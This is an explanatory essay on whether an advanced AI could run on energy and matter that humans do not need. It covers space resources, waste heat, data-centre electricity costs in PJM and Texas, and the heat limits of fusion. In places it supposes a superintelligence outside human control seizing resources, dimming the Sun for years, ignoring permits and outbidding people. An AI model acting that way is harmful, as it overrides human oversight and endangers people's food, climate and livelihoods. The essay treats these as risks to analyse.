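# Can AI Use Energy and Matter Without Competing with Humans?

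## The claim that AI could use what humans do not need

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on physical machines, which need energy, matter and somewhere to release heat. Many researchers worry that a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual and practical tasks, would end up taking the resources people live on, because it could pursue almost any goal better with more resources. Others accept that it would seek resources but doubt that it would take the ones humans use. They expect a very advanced AI to use sunlight that misses the Earth, rock in the asteroid belt, or energy from undiscovered physics, and to leave humans more or less alone.

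The disagreement is about *rival resources*, meaning resources that leave less for others when someone uses them. Oil and farmland are rival, but a mathematical proof is not. For the optimists to be right, it must be physically possible for an AI to run on something humans do not need. The AI must also choose to keep to that supply, even though doing so will put it at a disadvantage, which may be slight or severe. People who make the claim tend to argue that this is physically possible and assume that the AI would choose it.

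### Who makes the claim

The most common version of this claim relies on the size of space. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, wrote that space is hostile to humans but friendly to suitably designed robots, and that it offers far more resources than the biosphere, which receives "less than a billionth of the sun's light". He expected some AIs to remain fascinated with life, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", and most to be more interested in space, where self-replicating robot factories would transform the solar system and, within a few hundred thousand years, the galaxy. This offers humans limited reassurance, because AIs may lose their fascination with life once they understand it, and the light that reaches Earth would depend on what the factories build.

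The British astronomer Martin Rees, in *Why AI could be our best soldier in the war on climate*, reaches the same conclusion by considering what suits a machine. Inorganic minds would need no atmosphere or gravity, so he expects them to develop their greatest powers in deep space, away from Earth and even Mars. In Scientific American, he adds that they may prefer zero gravity, especially for building very large structures, and in Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* he calls Earth "far from optimal" for them. These arguments address where such minds might flourish, but not whether they would leave Earth's resources alone, since they could live in space and still extract materials from Earth.

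The biophysicist Gregory Stock argues in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from a 2026 book, that AI has no reason to compete with humans for their planet. Humans, he says, live in a thin, wet film on the Earth's surface and ask for little, while AI "does best in a cold vacuum" and would prefer space. His own account weakens this argument. He grants that Earth has advantages for AI, namely humans and the materials they extract for the machines. He also imagines a scheming AI wanting more power stations, more memory, as many advanced chips as possible and "huge quantities" of rare earth minerals, and remarks that people are already supplying all of it. Even if an AI might later be content in space, that list means heavy use of Earth's resources now. The cold vacuum is also less attractive than it seems, because a vacuum insulates, which is how a thermos flask keeps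 coffee hot.

In another version of the claim, the AI wants entirely different things from humans. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, an essay on an online forum, predicts that the economy of an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would separate from the human economy until the two hardly interacted, partly because the ASI would use resources that humans do not value highly. The essay gives these resources deliberately absurd names, such as "hyperwaffles", to show that humans would understand them no better than a medieval peasant would understand cryptocurrency mining. In the discussion below the essay, its defender adds that bacteria "value" carbon, while humans value money, love and internet memes. A critic replied that satisfying those higher values has taken vast amounts of farming and strip-mining. That seems right, and it is the main problem with this version.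 Cryptocurrency mining would have baffled a peasant, but it uses electricity, and an ASI's values could likewise be very strange without changing what its hardware consumes.

The essay's defender also argues that resources are abundant, since Earth makes up only 0.0003 per cent of the mass-energy (the energy equivalent of matter) in the solar system. The figure is correct, but nearly all the remainder is the Sun. Earth holds about half of the solid rock and metal in the inner solar system, and the whole asteroid belt has about 3 per cent of the Moon's mass. Energy is far more plentiful off Earth than on it, but the difference is much smaller for solid building material within easy reach of the Sun.

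The discussion lists conditions under which separation would fail: an ASI might run short of resources before it had developed alternatives, a resource without a substitute might exist only where humans live, or the ASI's goals might specifically require things that humans value. The first condition is the most worrying. One commenter could imagine a mature ASI having better options than Earth, but saw no reason to expect humans to survive while it was still developing them. He suggested that it might block the Sun for "a year or ten" to gain the computing power it needed to learn how to do without such measures. The defender agreed that the transition would be extremely dangerous and that nothing guarantees humans would get through it safely.

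The most open-ended version of the claim appeals to undiscovered physics. In another forum exchange, one participant argued that a mind incomparably more intelligent than humans would be unlikely to need what humans need, much as harvesting solar power has little to do with the survival of ants. A sceptic replied that ants need organic matter and humans need fossil fuels, nuclear power and solar power, but he put only question marks for what superintelligent machines would need. He suggested geothermal heat and a shell of collectors around the Sun, then asked what else there was: "Black holes? Some new kind of physics?" He did not call a new source impossible, but said the idea felt like magic to him, and added that more powerful sources have tended to do more damage, as drilling for oil does more than chopping wood. The first participant still thought it would be odd if humans already knew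 every energy source that a superintelligence could find. The history of physics gives that reply some support, since in 1900 no physicist could say what powers the Sun.

Two species can use entirely different fuels and still compete for ground, water or warmth. Ants burn no coal and use no electricity, yet people often destroy their nests to make way for a road or a solar farm.

Critics of all these versions reply that abundant resources elsewhere do not give an AI a reason to leave Earth's share untouched. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* takes this position.

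### Energy, heat and the laws that govern them

Power is the rate at which something uses energy. Physicists measure energy in joules and power in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A resting or lightly active person uses about 100 watts, which is 8.6 million joules a day, or about 2,000 kilocalories of food. The terawatt (TW), a trillion watts, is a convenient unit for the power use of whole civilisations.

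No process creates or destroys energy, so whatever energy an AI uses comes from a *source* and goes on to a *sink*. A source is the place from which the AI takes energy or matter, and a sink is the place where it puts the waste. Discussions of AI and resources cover sinks much less than sources, though the same number of joules has to pass through both.

If energy never disappears, it may seem odd that anyone can run out of it. The second law of thermodynamics supplies the reason. Energy tends to spread out, and once it has spread evenly it can no longer drive anything. The sea holds an enormous quantity of heat, but a ship whose surroundings are all at the same temperature as the water cannot run its engines on that heat. *Free energy* is the part of a system's energy that can still do work, and it is what engines, animals and computers actually consume. Nearly all of it ends up as *waste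 heat*. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of electricity gives off a gigawatt of heat, however brilliant the thoughts inside it. (Computing also has a floor of its own, the Landauer limit on the energy needed to erase a bit.)

Averaged over time, Earth sends back to space almost exactly as much energy as it absorbs from the Sun, but the energy arrives in a more useful form than it leaves. Sunlight comes from a surface at nearly 5,800 kelvins (K, degrees counted from absolute zero). Earth returns the energy as infrared radiation characteristic of a body at about 255 K, emitting about twenty low-energy photons for each high-energy one it absorbs. Weather, forests and farms all depend on this difference.

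In space there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a hot object has to radiate it. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the amount:

P = σAT⁴

Here P is the radiated power, A the surface area, T the temperature in kelvins and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴. The formula holds for a perfect emitter; real surfaces radiate somewhat less. Because power rises with the fourth power of temperature, a square metre radiates about 460 watts at 300 K, the temperature of a warm day, but sixteen times as much, about 7,300 watts, at 600 K, and only a twentieth of a watt at 30 K. An AI that runs cold therefore needs very large radiators. Compact radiators have to be hot, which wastes the free energy that high-temperature heat still contains.

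The same law applies to Earth as a whole. Earth loses almost all its heat by radiating it to space, so releasing additional heat here warms the planet until the outgoing radiation catches up. Earth's capacity to shed heat without warming is therefore a rival resource, and a machine on Earth would compete with humans for it even if the machine drew its energy from a source no human will ever be able to use.

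### The scales involved

The quantities in this debate differ by so many powers of ten that intuition is little help.

| Flow of energy | Power | Compared with world energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies (8 billion at 100 W) | 0.8 TW | one twenty-fifth |
| World energy use (633 EJ a year) | about 20 TW | 1 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | about 174,000 TW | about 8,700 times |
| The Sun's total output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W, or 380 trillion TW | about 19 trillion times |

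An exajoule (EJ) is 10¹⁸ joules. The figure for sunlight is the amount that reaches the top of the atmosphere. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30 per cent of it back into space.

Dividing the last row by the one above it shows that Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Schmidhuber's "less than a billionth" is therefore accurate, and the actual share is less than half a billionth. The optimists are plainly right about quantity. But the first row is a poor measure of what humans require, and conflict looks absurd when that row is taken as the human requirement and the last row as the supply.

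### What humans need

"Human needs" can mean food energy, an industrial society or a habitable planet, and the three differ by a factor of about 200,000.

Food is the smallest of these, and even for food, 0.8 TW is far too low. That is the energy human bodies burn, without the energy needed to grow the food. Crops store around one per cent or less of the sunlight that falls on them, so 0.8 TW of food needs at least 80 TW of light. The real figure is much higher because fields lie bare for part of the year, people eat only part of each plant, and livestock eat much of the harvest. The world's cropland, about 1.6 billion hectares, receives an average of about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre over day and night. That comes to around 3,200 TW, or four thousand times what human bodies burn, before including pasture.

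An industrial society needs the 20 TW in the second row, along with metals, fresh water, land and working supply chains. Even if an AI left people their farms, those farms could not feed eight billion people without industry. Factories make nitrogen fertiliser mostly from natural gas, and by common estimates that fertiliser feeds roughly half of the world's population.

Keeping Earth habitable takes nearly all of the 174,000 TW of sunlight that reaches it. This light keeps the oceans liquid and drives the rain, though it can look like surplus because people and machines use hardly any of it directly. Evaporation alone takes up about 40,000 TW. A rough estimate from the Stefan–Boltzmann law is that Earth would cool by about 0.6 degrees if it lost one per cent of its sunlight, before any response from ice and clouds. A ten per cent loss would cool it by between six and seven degrees, about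 the difference between the present climate and the coldest part of the last ice age. *Welfare biology and AI*, another forum essay, describes the extreme case, in which collectors enclose the Sun and leave no light for Earth. Photosynthesis stops and the surface freezes within months, but the oceans take centuries to freeze because they store so much heat.

Even on this most demanding reading, humans need less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. But they need the specific portion that reaches Earth, and they need the planet to stay cool and intact.

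### Four questions for any proposed supply

Anyone who proposes an AI that competes with nobody has to explain where its energy and matter would come from, where its waste heat would go, what its builders must take from Earth before it works, and whether it would go on to use more. One good answer is not enough. For example, if an AI ran on 1 TW of solar power, a twentieth of present world energy use, from desert land that nobody farms, that would explain where its energy comes from but leave the other questions open.

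The AI's power source is about as harmless as a source on Earth can be. Solar panels in a sunny desert yield roughly 50 watts per square metre averaged over day and night, so the AI needs 20,000 square kilometres of them, about the area of Slovenia. The Sahara covers about nine million square kilometres, and the panels take no power from any farm or factory.

The panels add more than 1 TW of heat to Earth. Pale sand reflects a third or more of the light that falls on it, while dark panels reflect very little, so the desert now absorbs about 1.5 TW that used to go back to space. This includes the energy converted to electricity, which becomes heat in the AI's computers. The added heat is about 0.001% of the roughly 122,000 TW that Earth already absorbs.

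This AI would first compete with people while its solar panels were being built. Supplying an average of 1 TW takes about 4 TW of peak capacity, since panels produce no power at night. At roughly ten tonnes of silver per gigawatt, a typical figure for recent panels, the builders need 40,000 tonnes, or about a year and a half of the world's mine output. They also need glass, copper, factories, and power to run those factories before the first panel delivers anything, and human buyers want all of these too. Even in far larger projects, a machine that will eventually get all its energy and material from the Sun or the asteroids still has to start with metal, fuel and launch sites on Earth.

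If the AI's energy use keeps growing, an abundant source only postpones the conflict with humans. At 10 per cent growth a year from 1 TW, solar panels would fill the Sahara after about 64 years. After 127 years the AI would need as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and after a little over 350 years it would need the entire output of the Sun. An AI with a task it can finish might never need more than 1 TW, but one whose goal is always better served by more energy would have no reason to stop there. The physical facts about solar power don't determine which kind people will build.

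## Data centres on today's power grids

AI runs in data centres, buildings full of computers that mostly draw electricity from the same grids as homes and factories. This is the only case in which anyone can measure how AI and humans share a supply. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025, a rise of 17 per cent, and projects 950 TWh for 2030, around 3 per cent of the world's electricity. The 2025 total is an average of 55 gigawatts (GW), less than 0.3 per cent of the 20 TW that humanity uses across all forms of energy.

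Many data centres do ordinary work such as storing files. Electricity use at those built for AI grew by 50 per cent in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. This growth came even though the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. The IEA estimates that replacing every conventional internet search in the world with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year. But more people use AI each year, and newer uses such as generating video or doing long tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

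Data centre load is also spread unevenly around the world. Data centres use about 4.5 per cent of electricity in the United States, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, expects that share to reach 9.5 to 15 per cent by the end of the decade (Marshall, *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, 2026). US data centres cluster in a few regions, above all the territory of PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM expected its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW of that, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

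### How a data centre can raise a household's bill

Customers in PJM pay for electricity and, separately, for *capacity*, which is a supplier's promise to be available when demand peaks. PJM buys capacity at auction, normally three years ahead. It forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve, and accepts offers, starting with the cheapest, until it has enough. Every accepted supplier gets the same price. If a developer plans a large data centre, the forecast rises and PJM has to accept more expensive offers. This raises the price of all the capacity it buys, including the part that serves homes whose electricity use has not changed.

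The sums are large because the higher price applies to all the capacity PJM buys. In July 2026 PJM bought 138,318 megawatts at $325 per megawatt per day. Over a year that costs $16.4 billion, and each extra dollar on the daily price adds about $50 million. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) records a price of $28.92 four auctions earlier. The price jumped to $269.92 in the next auction and has since stayed at a temporary cap. Phillips's *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* cites a PJM simulation in which, without the cap, the July price would have reached $554.72 and the total $29.7 billion.

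PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much data centres add to the cost of a capacity auction by calculating what the auction would have cost without their demand. It attributed $6.5 billion of the December 2025 auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centres, including about $6.2 billion to ones not yet built, Utility Dive reported. The firm's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centres accounted for $6.3 billion in the July 2026 auction and $29.4 billion, or 46 per cent of all capacity charges, over four auctions.

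These are the best regional figures available, but they are estimates based on a hypothetical market. The calculation uses suppliers' actual offers, although with less demand some plants might have closed and others might never have opened. Bowring also has a position in the dispute, since he wants PJM to buy capacity for data centres separately. PJM (2026) points out that $16.4 billion overstates what customers pay, because some of them own power plants or have contracts at other prices. Capacity is also only one part of the cost of power. According to Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, data centres accounted for 9 per cent of PJM's total wholesale costs in the part of 2026 that the monitor had reviewed by August. Those total costs rose by 46 per cent to $56.7 billion.

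High prices have attracted few new suppliers, whose entry should bring prices down again. The July auction drew only 525 megawatts of new plants and upgrades, and PJM fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability standard. New Jersey's regulators think investors are holding back because nobody knows how many of the planned data centres will be built and because PJM may change its rules. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report*, on the previous auction, also blamed "global supply chain friction". The reserve in that auction was 14.4 per cent, against a target of 20. The price cap stops the shortage from pushing prices higher, but it leaves everyone on the grid at greater risk of blackouts.

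The risk of paying for data centres that never open has led to a dispute over whether to delay PJM's next capacity auction, scheduled for December 2026. The monitor and consumer advocates from several states asked PJM to postpone it until forecast data centres were removed from the demand figures (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from forecast*). The monitor warned that including them could add $5 billion to $10 billion in costs. PJM's board refused. It replied that buying less capacity would hurt reliability in a region that was already short (Phillips, *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*). Both sides have a point, since the forecast may be too high and the region already lacks capacity.

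Data centres can also raise household bills through shared grid upgrades. A large data centre may need new high-voltage lines, and PJM divides the cost of many such lines among customers across its region. Maryland's consumer advocate had said of the earlier capacity auction that hardly any of the data centres involved were in Maryland. He later complained to federal regulators that PJM's cost-sharing rules assign the state's customers $2 billion of the cost of lines built for data centres, which would add about $1.6 billion to their bills over ten years.

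Data centres also compete with utilities for equipment. The IEA reports that worldwide orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025, and it expects AI's growing power density to strain the supply of transformers. A utility that needs a turbine to replace an old power station now has to wait longer or pay more, and it passes the cost on to its customers even if no data centre connects to its grid.

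The effect on household bills varies widely. *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant*, from theenergynewsbeat, reports that in June 2025 New Jersey's utility board called PJM's capacity prices "the main driver" of increases of $22.67 to $28.02 a month. Data centres account for only part of these increases, because other factors also raised capacity prices. For 2026/27, Maryland's consumer advocate expected monthly bills to rise by $2.50 for customers of one utility and, after credits, to fall by $3.36 for customers of another.

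### How it can lower the bill

Much of an electricity bill pays for poles, wires and power stations that cost about the same however much electricity customers use. If a new customer buys power without making the utility build anything, it pays part of that fixed cost, which other customers would otherwise pay.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 20 TWh a year, so each kilowatt-hour includes 5 cents of fixed cost. A data centre then starts buying 2 TWh a year, a steady load of about 230 megawatts. If the existing equipment can supply it, the same $1 billion is spread over 22 TWh, the fixed cost falls to about 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year saves $45. But if the data centre needs new lines and plants that cost $150 million a year, and the utility charges all its customers for them, the fixed cost rises to about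 5.2 cents and the same household pays $23 a year more than before. The household breaks even if the new equipment costs $100 million a year, which is what the data centre would contribute to fixed costs at the old rate.

The outcome therefore depends on how much spare capacity a grid has and who pays to expand it. The IEA similarly concludes that growth in demand can lower prices where supply is ample and raise them where it is tight.

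Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared electricity prices across US states from 2019 to 2024 using a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. Inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where electricity use grew most and generally rose in states where use shrank, the American Public Power Association reported. The estimated effect of demand growth was among the most stable results in the analysis.

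This is good evidence that demand can grow without raising bills. But it covers all kinds of demand, and factories and data centres tend to go where power is cheap, so low prices may have caused some of the growth. The period also ends before June 2025, when PJM's first very high capacity price took effect. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, notes that Berkeley Lab found the pattern everywhere except in the PJM region. It also cites a Georgia Tech working paper that compared retail rates in a subset of US counties before and after their first data centre arrived and found a small average increase.

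The two bodies of evidence are fairly consistent. American grids had spare capacity for years, and new customers helped pay for it. PJM no longer has spare capacity, so the next large customer brings costs that its payments may not cover.

### Data centres that bring their own power

If sharing a grid causes the problems, a data centre could generate its own electricity instead of using the grid. This comes closest, among present arrangements, to an AI that does not compete with humans for energy.

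If a developer powers a data centre that uses a steady gigawatt with on-site gas turbines and no grid connection, PJM or any other grid operator does not have to buy capacity or build lines for it. Households therefore do not pay higher bills because the data centre raised the capacity auction price or required shared grid upgrades.

However, leaving the grid increases competition for turbines, which are already in short supply. An isolated AI data centre needs spare capacity because machines break down and need servicing, and because its load can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. On a grid, thousands of customers share the reserves that cover breakdowns, but an isolated site has to keep its own. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the demand it serves. The one-gigawatt data centre would therefore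 need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, compared with roughly 1.2 GW under PJM's target reserve of 20 per cent.

The gas also comes from a shared supply. At 50 per cent efficiency, generating a steady gigawatt of electricity requires two gigawatts of gas, or about 63 million gigajoules a year, roughly as much as a million American homes with gas heating use. If many such sites open in one region, they bid up gas prices for homes and grid power stations, so some of the cost still ends up on the electricity bills that the developer had avoided.

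The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images showed land clearing or construction at about a fifth of the American projects. Because turbines are so scarce, the IEA doubts that on-site gas is reliably faster than waiting for a grid connection, and most developers still prefer the grid.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, has proposed something in between in *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026). Data centres would stay on the grid, but each new one would have to sign a 15-year contract with a new power plant in the same part of the grid. The plant's output would have to follow the data centre's demand hour by hour, so a solar farm alone would not qualify, though one with batteries could. Upgraded or reopened plants would not count either, because otherwise developers could buy up existing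 supply and call it new. Data centres that failed to find a plant would have to buy new capacity in a separate auction, and the grid operator could cut power to those that did neither.

This plan would protect other customers from most of the capacity cost, which is what the largest technology companies say they want. In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House to shield consumers from price rises due to data centres. Bowring says they cannot keep that promise under PJM's current rules. But his plan changes who pays for the new plants without speeding up the production of turbines.

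### The Texas pause

Texas provided a partial test of whether self-powered data centres are really independent of the grid. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). Developers had asked to connect 474 GW of new demand, about 90 per cent of it for data centres, while the grid's record demand was 91 GW, according to Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*. ERCOT stopped studying the requests the same day and stopped letting large data centres switch on.

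The order concerned grid connections. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) said that sites running only on their own power "may not be subject" to it. In Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), lawyers advised developers who wanted to open quickly to consider starting without a connection to ERCOT's grid. For a few weeks, it seemed that data centres could avoid the pause by staying off the grid.

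Avoiding the grid soon became harder. ERCOT began a second audit to examine how data centres of 25 megawatts or more that had not yet started up would affect local communities. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* describes the audit's questions about on-site power, water and cooling. Then, on 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to halt the permits that data centres were seeking. A gas plant normally needs an air permit from that agency, so this second pause could stop even a data centre that planned to generate its own power instead of using the grid.

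Permits resumed on 16 November, after ERCOT had finished collecting information about local effects, but the grid pause continued. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reported no public sign that it had ended as of 28 November, and ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December. While permits were available and the grid pause remained in place, self-powered sites again had an advantage, though there is no public count of how many developers used it.

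In September ERCOT also sorted the requests and excluded 373 projects totalling 302.2 GW from the study, so the queue was much smaller than it had looked. The chair of the state's utility commission had already said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects totalling 66.4 GW in its top tier and 158 totalling 127.9 GW in a second. The top tier alone would add demand equal to more than two thirds of the record peak. The commission's staff have since proposed a standard contract under which large customers would pay the full cost of the facilities that connect them.

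### Water, land and memory chips

The world's data centres give off about 55 GW of waste heat, far too little to warm the planet noticeably, but each site has to remove its own heat, and evaporating water is a cheap way to do it. Evaporating a litre removes about 2.4 million joules, so a site that shed a steady gigawatt by evaporation alone would lose some 36,000 tonnes of water a day. Real sites use a mixture of cooling methods. Google reported that its data centres consumed about 6.1 billion US gallons (23 million cubic metres) of water in 2023. Cooling with air reduces competition for water but increases competition for grid electricity, because it uses more power.

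Land is the smallest of these problems. When Meta announced its large data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, the site was 2,250 acres, or about nine square kilometres. A thousand sites of that size would cover an area equal to less than 0.1 per cent of the world's cropland. People who live beside a data centre may still object to noise, traffic or the loss of a particular field.

Memory chips are a tighter constraint. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, a stacked type that moves data very fast, and the IEA expects the current shortage of it to last until at least the end of 2027. Manufacturers make it from the same silicon wafers as the memory in phones and laptops, but Micron, one of the three main producers, has said that it needs about three times as much wafer per gigabyte. Until the industry builds more factories, each gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory displaces about three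 that could have gone into consumer devices.

### Competition under human rules

All the effects measured here occurred in a regulated market. Data centre owners pay for power, regulators cap prices and reassign costs, and a governor can halt construction with a letter. Household bills are therefore a poor guide to what a superintelligence outside human control would do. A rise of $20 a month reflects the price of a scarce resource when its users have to buy it. A system that could take resources without buying them would leave no such record, and even a fall in bills would not be evidence that it would leave any for humans.

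The market also protects humans less well than it may appear to. By common industry estimates, a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $40 billion or more, most of it for chips that last perhaps five years. That is at least $8 billion a year, compared with about $0.7 billion for electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. If a shortage doubled the price of power, the owner's costs would rise by about 8 per cent, while the energy part of a household's bill would double, so the household would be the one to turn off its heating. If AI came to earn far more from each kilowatt-hour than people can afford to pay, it could legally outbid them.

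People could still vote to change the rules, as they are now trying to do in PJM and Texas. Rule changes work because the companies that own today's AI obey permits and depend on grid connections that officials can refuse. Refusing a permit or a connection would not stop an AI that ignored permits and had its own power plants.

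## Unlimited energy from fusion, used on Earth

Nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. An AI with its own cheap fusion plants would not have to bid against households for gas or a grid connection. Fusion is the usual example of unlimited energy, and its fuel supply is nearly unlimited.

The most plentiful fuel is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Every cubic metre of seawater contains about 33 grams of it, and complete fusion would release 347 gigajoules per gram. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates that all the deuterium in the oceans would yield 15.8 trillion exajoules, more than 20 million times the energy in the world's remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. At the present rate of energy use, 633 exajoules a year, it would last 25 billion years, about five times as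 long as the Sun has left.

The first fusion plants will probably fuse deuterium with tritium, because that reaction is the easiest. Tritium is an even heavier form of hydrogen that barely exists in nature, so each plant has to make its own from lithium, which battery makers also want. Supplying the world's current 20 TW this way would consume roughly a tenth of the lithium now mined each year. The reactors also need metal. ITER, the international experimental reactor under construction in France, weighs about 23,000 tonnes and should release 500 megawatts of fusion heat. Enough of these machines to supply 20 TW would weigh about half as much as the steel the world makes in a year. Neither shortage has to be permanent, since seawater holds far more lithium than the world's mines and later reactors may run on deuterium alone, but the heat is harder to avoid.

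### How much the heat warms the planet

Fusion releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the nuclei. Nearly all of it ends as heat on Earth, and the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat to space. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how far it warms from a simple balance, which applies to an average square metre of the Earth's surface:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

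The left side is the heat coming in. S is the strength of sunlight at Earth's distance, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the share Earth reflects, about 0.3. Dividing by four averages the sunlight over the whole globe, including the night side, which gives 238 watts of absorbed sunlight per square metre. Q is the heat machines release. The right side is the Stefan–Boltzmann law for a surface at temperature T, multiplied by a factor τ because the greenhouse effect lets only part of the surface's radiation escape.

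With no machines, T is about 288 K. A one per cent rise in T raises T⁴, and so the outgoing radiation, by about four per cent. For small amounts of heat, this four cancels the four in the sunlight term, τ drops out, and the balance becomes:

ΔT/T ≈ Q/((1 − A)S)

The denominator is 0.7 × 1,360, or 952 watts per square metre. To warm the surface by 1 K from 288 K, Q has to be 952/288, or about 3.3 watts per square metre. Over the whole Earth that is 1,700 TW, about 85 times present energy use. If fusion plants turn 40 per cent of their heat into electricity, as good steam plants do, an AI could use 680 TW of electricity while warming the surface by 1 K. That is more than 12,000 times what all data centres use now.

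The direct heat from humanity's present energy use is a negligible part of today's climate problem. It amounts to about 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms the surface by around a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much.

The formula probably underestimates the warming, as Balbi and Lingam acknowledge, because it leaves out feedbacks that amplify warming. For example, melting ice exposes darker ground, and warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. They applied the formula to the heat that the continental United States and western Europe might release by 2100, about 1.2 watts per square metre, and got 0.36 K of warming, while earlier climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54 K. The gap may be wider for the planet as a whole. By the usual estimate, doubling carbon dioxide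 adds nearly 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the surface by about 3 K. If fusion heat caused as much warming per watt, it would take only about 660 TW, or 33 times present energy use, to warm the surface by one degree.

### Making room for more heat

Solar panels on the ground add less heat than fusion, because the only heat they add comes from light that the ground used to reflect. In Balbi and Lingam's formula, perfectly black panels add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of sunlight they collect, since Earth reflects 30 per cent of its light. Real panels convert only about a fifth of the sunlight to electricity, so the desert panels in the earlier example add 1.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. A fusion plant at 40 per cent efficiency adds 2.5 watts. Panels add much less heat over dark ground such as forest, but building them there means clearing the forest.

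*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" because they only redirect heat that the Sun already supplies. This is about right for wind, but it understates the heat added by solar panels on sand.

An AI that used solar power to protect the climate would need a lot of land. At 50 watts per square metre, generating 680 TW would take 13.6 million square kilometres of sunny desert, which is about 1.5 times the area of the Sahara, or 85 per cent of the area of the world's cropland. Perfect panels covering the whole planet would collect 174,000 TW, warm the surface by about 27 K, and leave no light for plants.

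The AI could try to cool the Earth in other ways. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the air, shades in space, and even moving the planet to a wider orbit. Blocking one per cent of sunlight would offset about 1,200 TW of heat, but it would also reduce the light reaching every field by one per cent. Removing all the greenhouse gases that people have added would let the AI release about 1,400 TW of heat without warming the Earth more than those gases would have. But an AI could do that only once, and it would use up cooling that humans would have wanted for themselves.

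AI might radiate heat directly to space from very hot surfaces, so that less heat warmed the air and sea. At 600 K, radiators with a total area slightly smaller than the United Kingdom's would emit 1,700 TW. But air and clouds would absorb much of that radiation, and ordinary computers cannot run at 600 K. Pumping heat from coolant at 350 K up to 600 K takes at least 0.7 joules of work for every joule removed, and that work also becomes heat.

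Zhu and Zhu suggest that AI could offset the heat it produces by making the rest of the economy less wasteful. They imagine that one joule of computing might save ten joules elsewhere. In their example, finding better routes for the world's 40,000 large ships takes little computing and saves tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. Such savings are plausible, but they cannot exceed the heat that people produce now, which is about 20 TW. Eliminating all of it would offset just over one per cent of the heat that would warm the planet by a degree.

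### Sixty-seven years to a boiling planet

Mikhail Budyko, a Soviet climate scientist, warned in 1969 that human heat would rival the Sun's in less than two centuries if energy use kept growing at its then rate. Nachtrieb and Smith repeat this kind of calculation for AI. They assume that energy use grows exponentially at a rate r, and work out when it will hit a given limit:

t = k/r

Here k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to present use. Because k is a logarithm, growing demand reaches even enormous limits surprisingly soon. If demand grows 15 per cent a year, after 61 years it matches all the sunlight that reaches Earth. After 67 years it reaches the "Kelvin limit", when waste heat raises Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. The oceans' deuterium runs out after 147 years, and demand matches the Sun's whole output after 204. After about 237 years, a civilisation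 spreading from star to star would have to travel faster than light to keep growing at that rate.

These dates show that heat would limit fusion on Earth before fuel would. By the time the deuterium ran out, the Earth's surface would have to be above 7,000 K, hotter than the Sun's, to radiate away the power being released.

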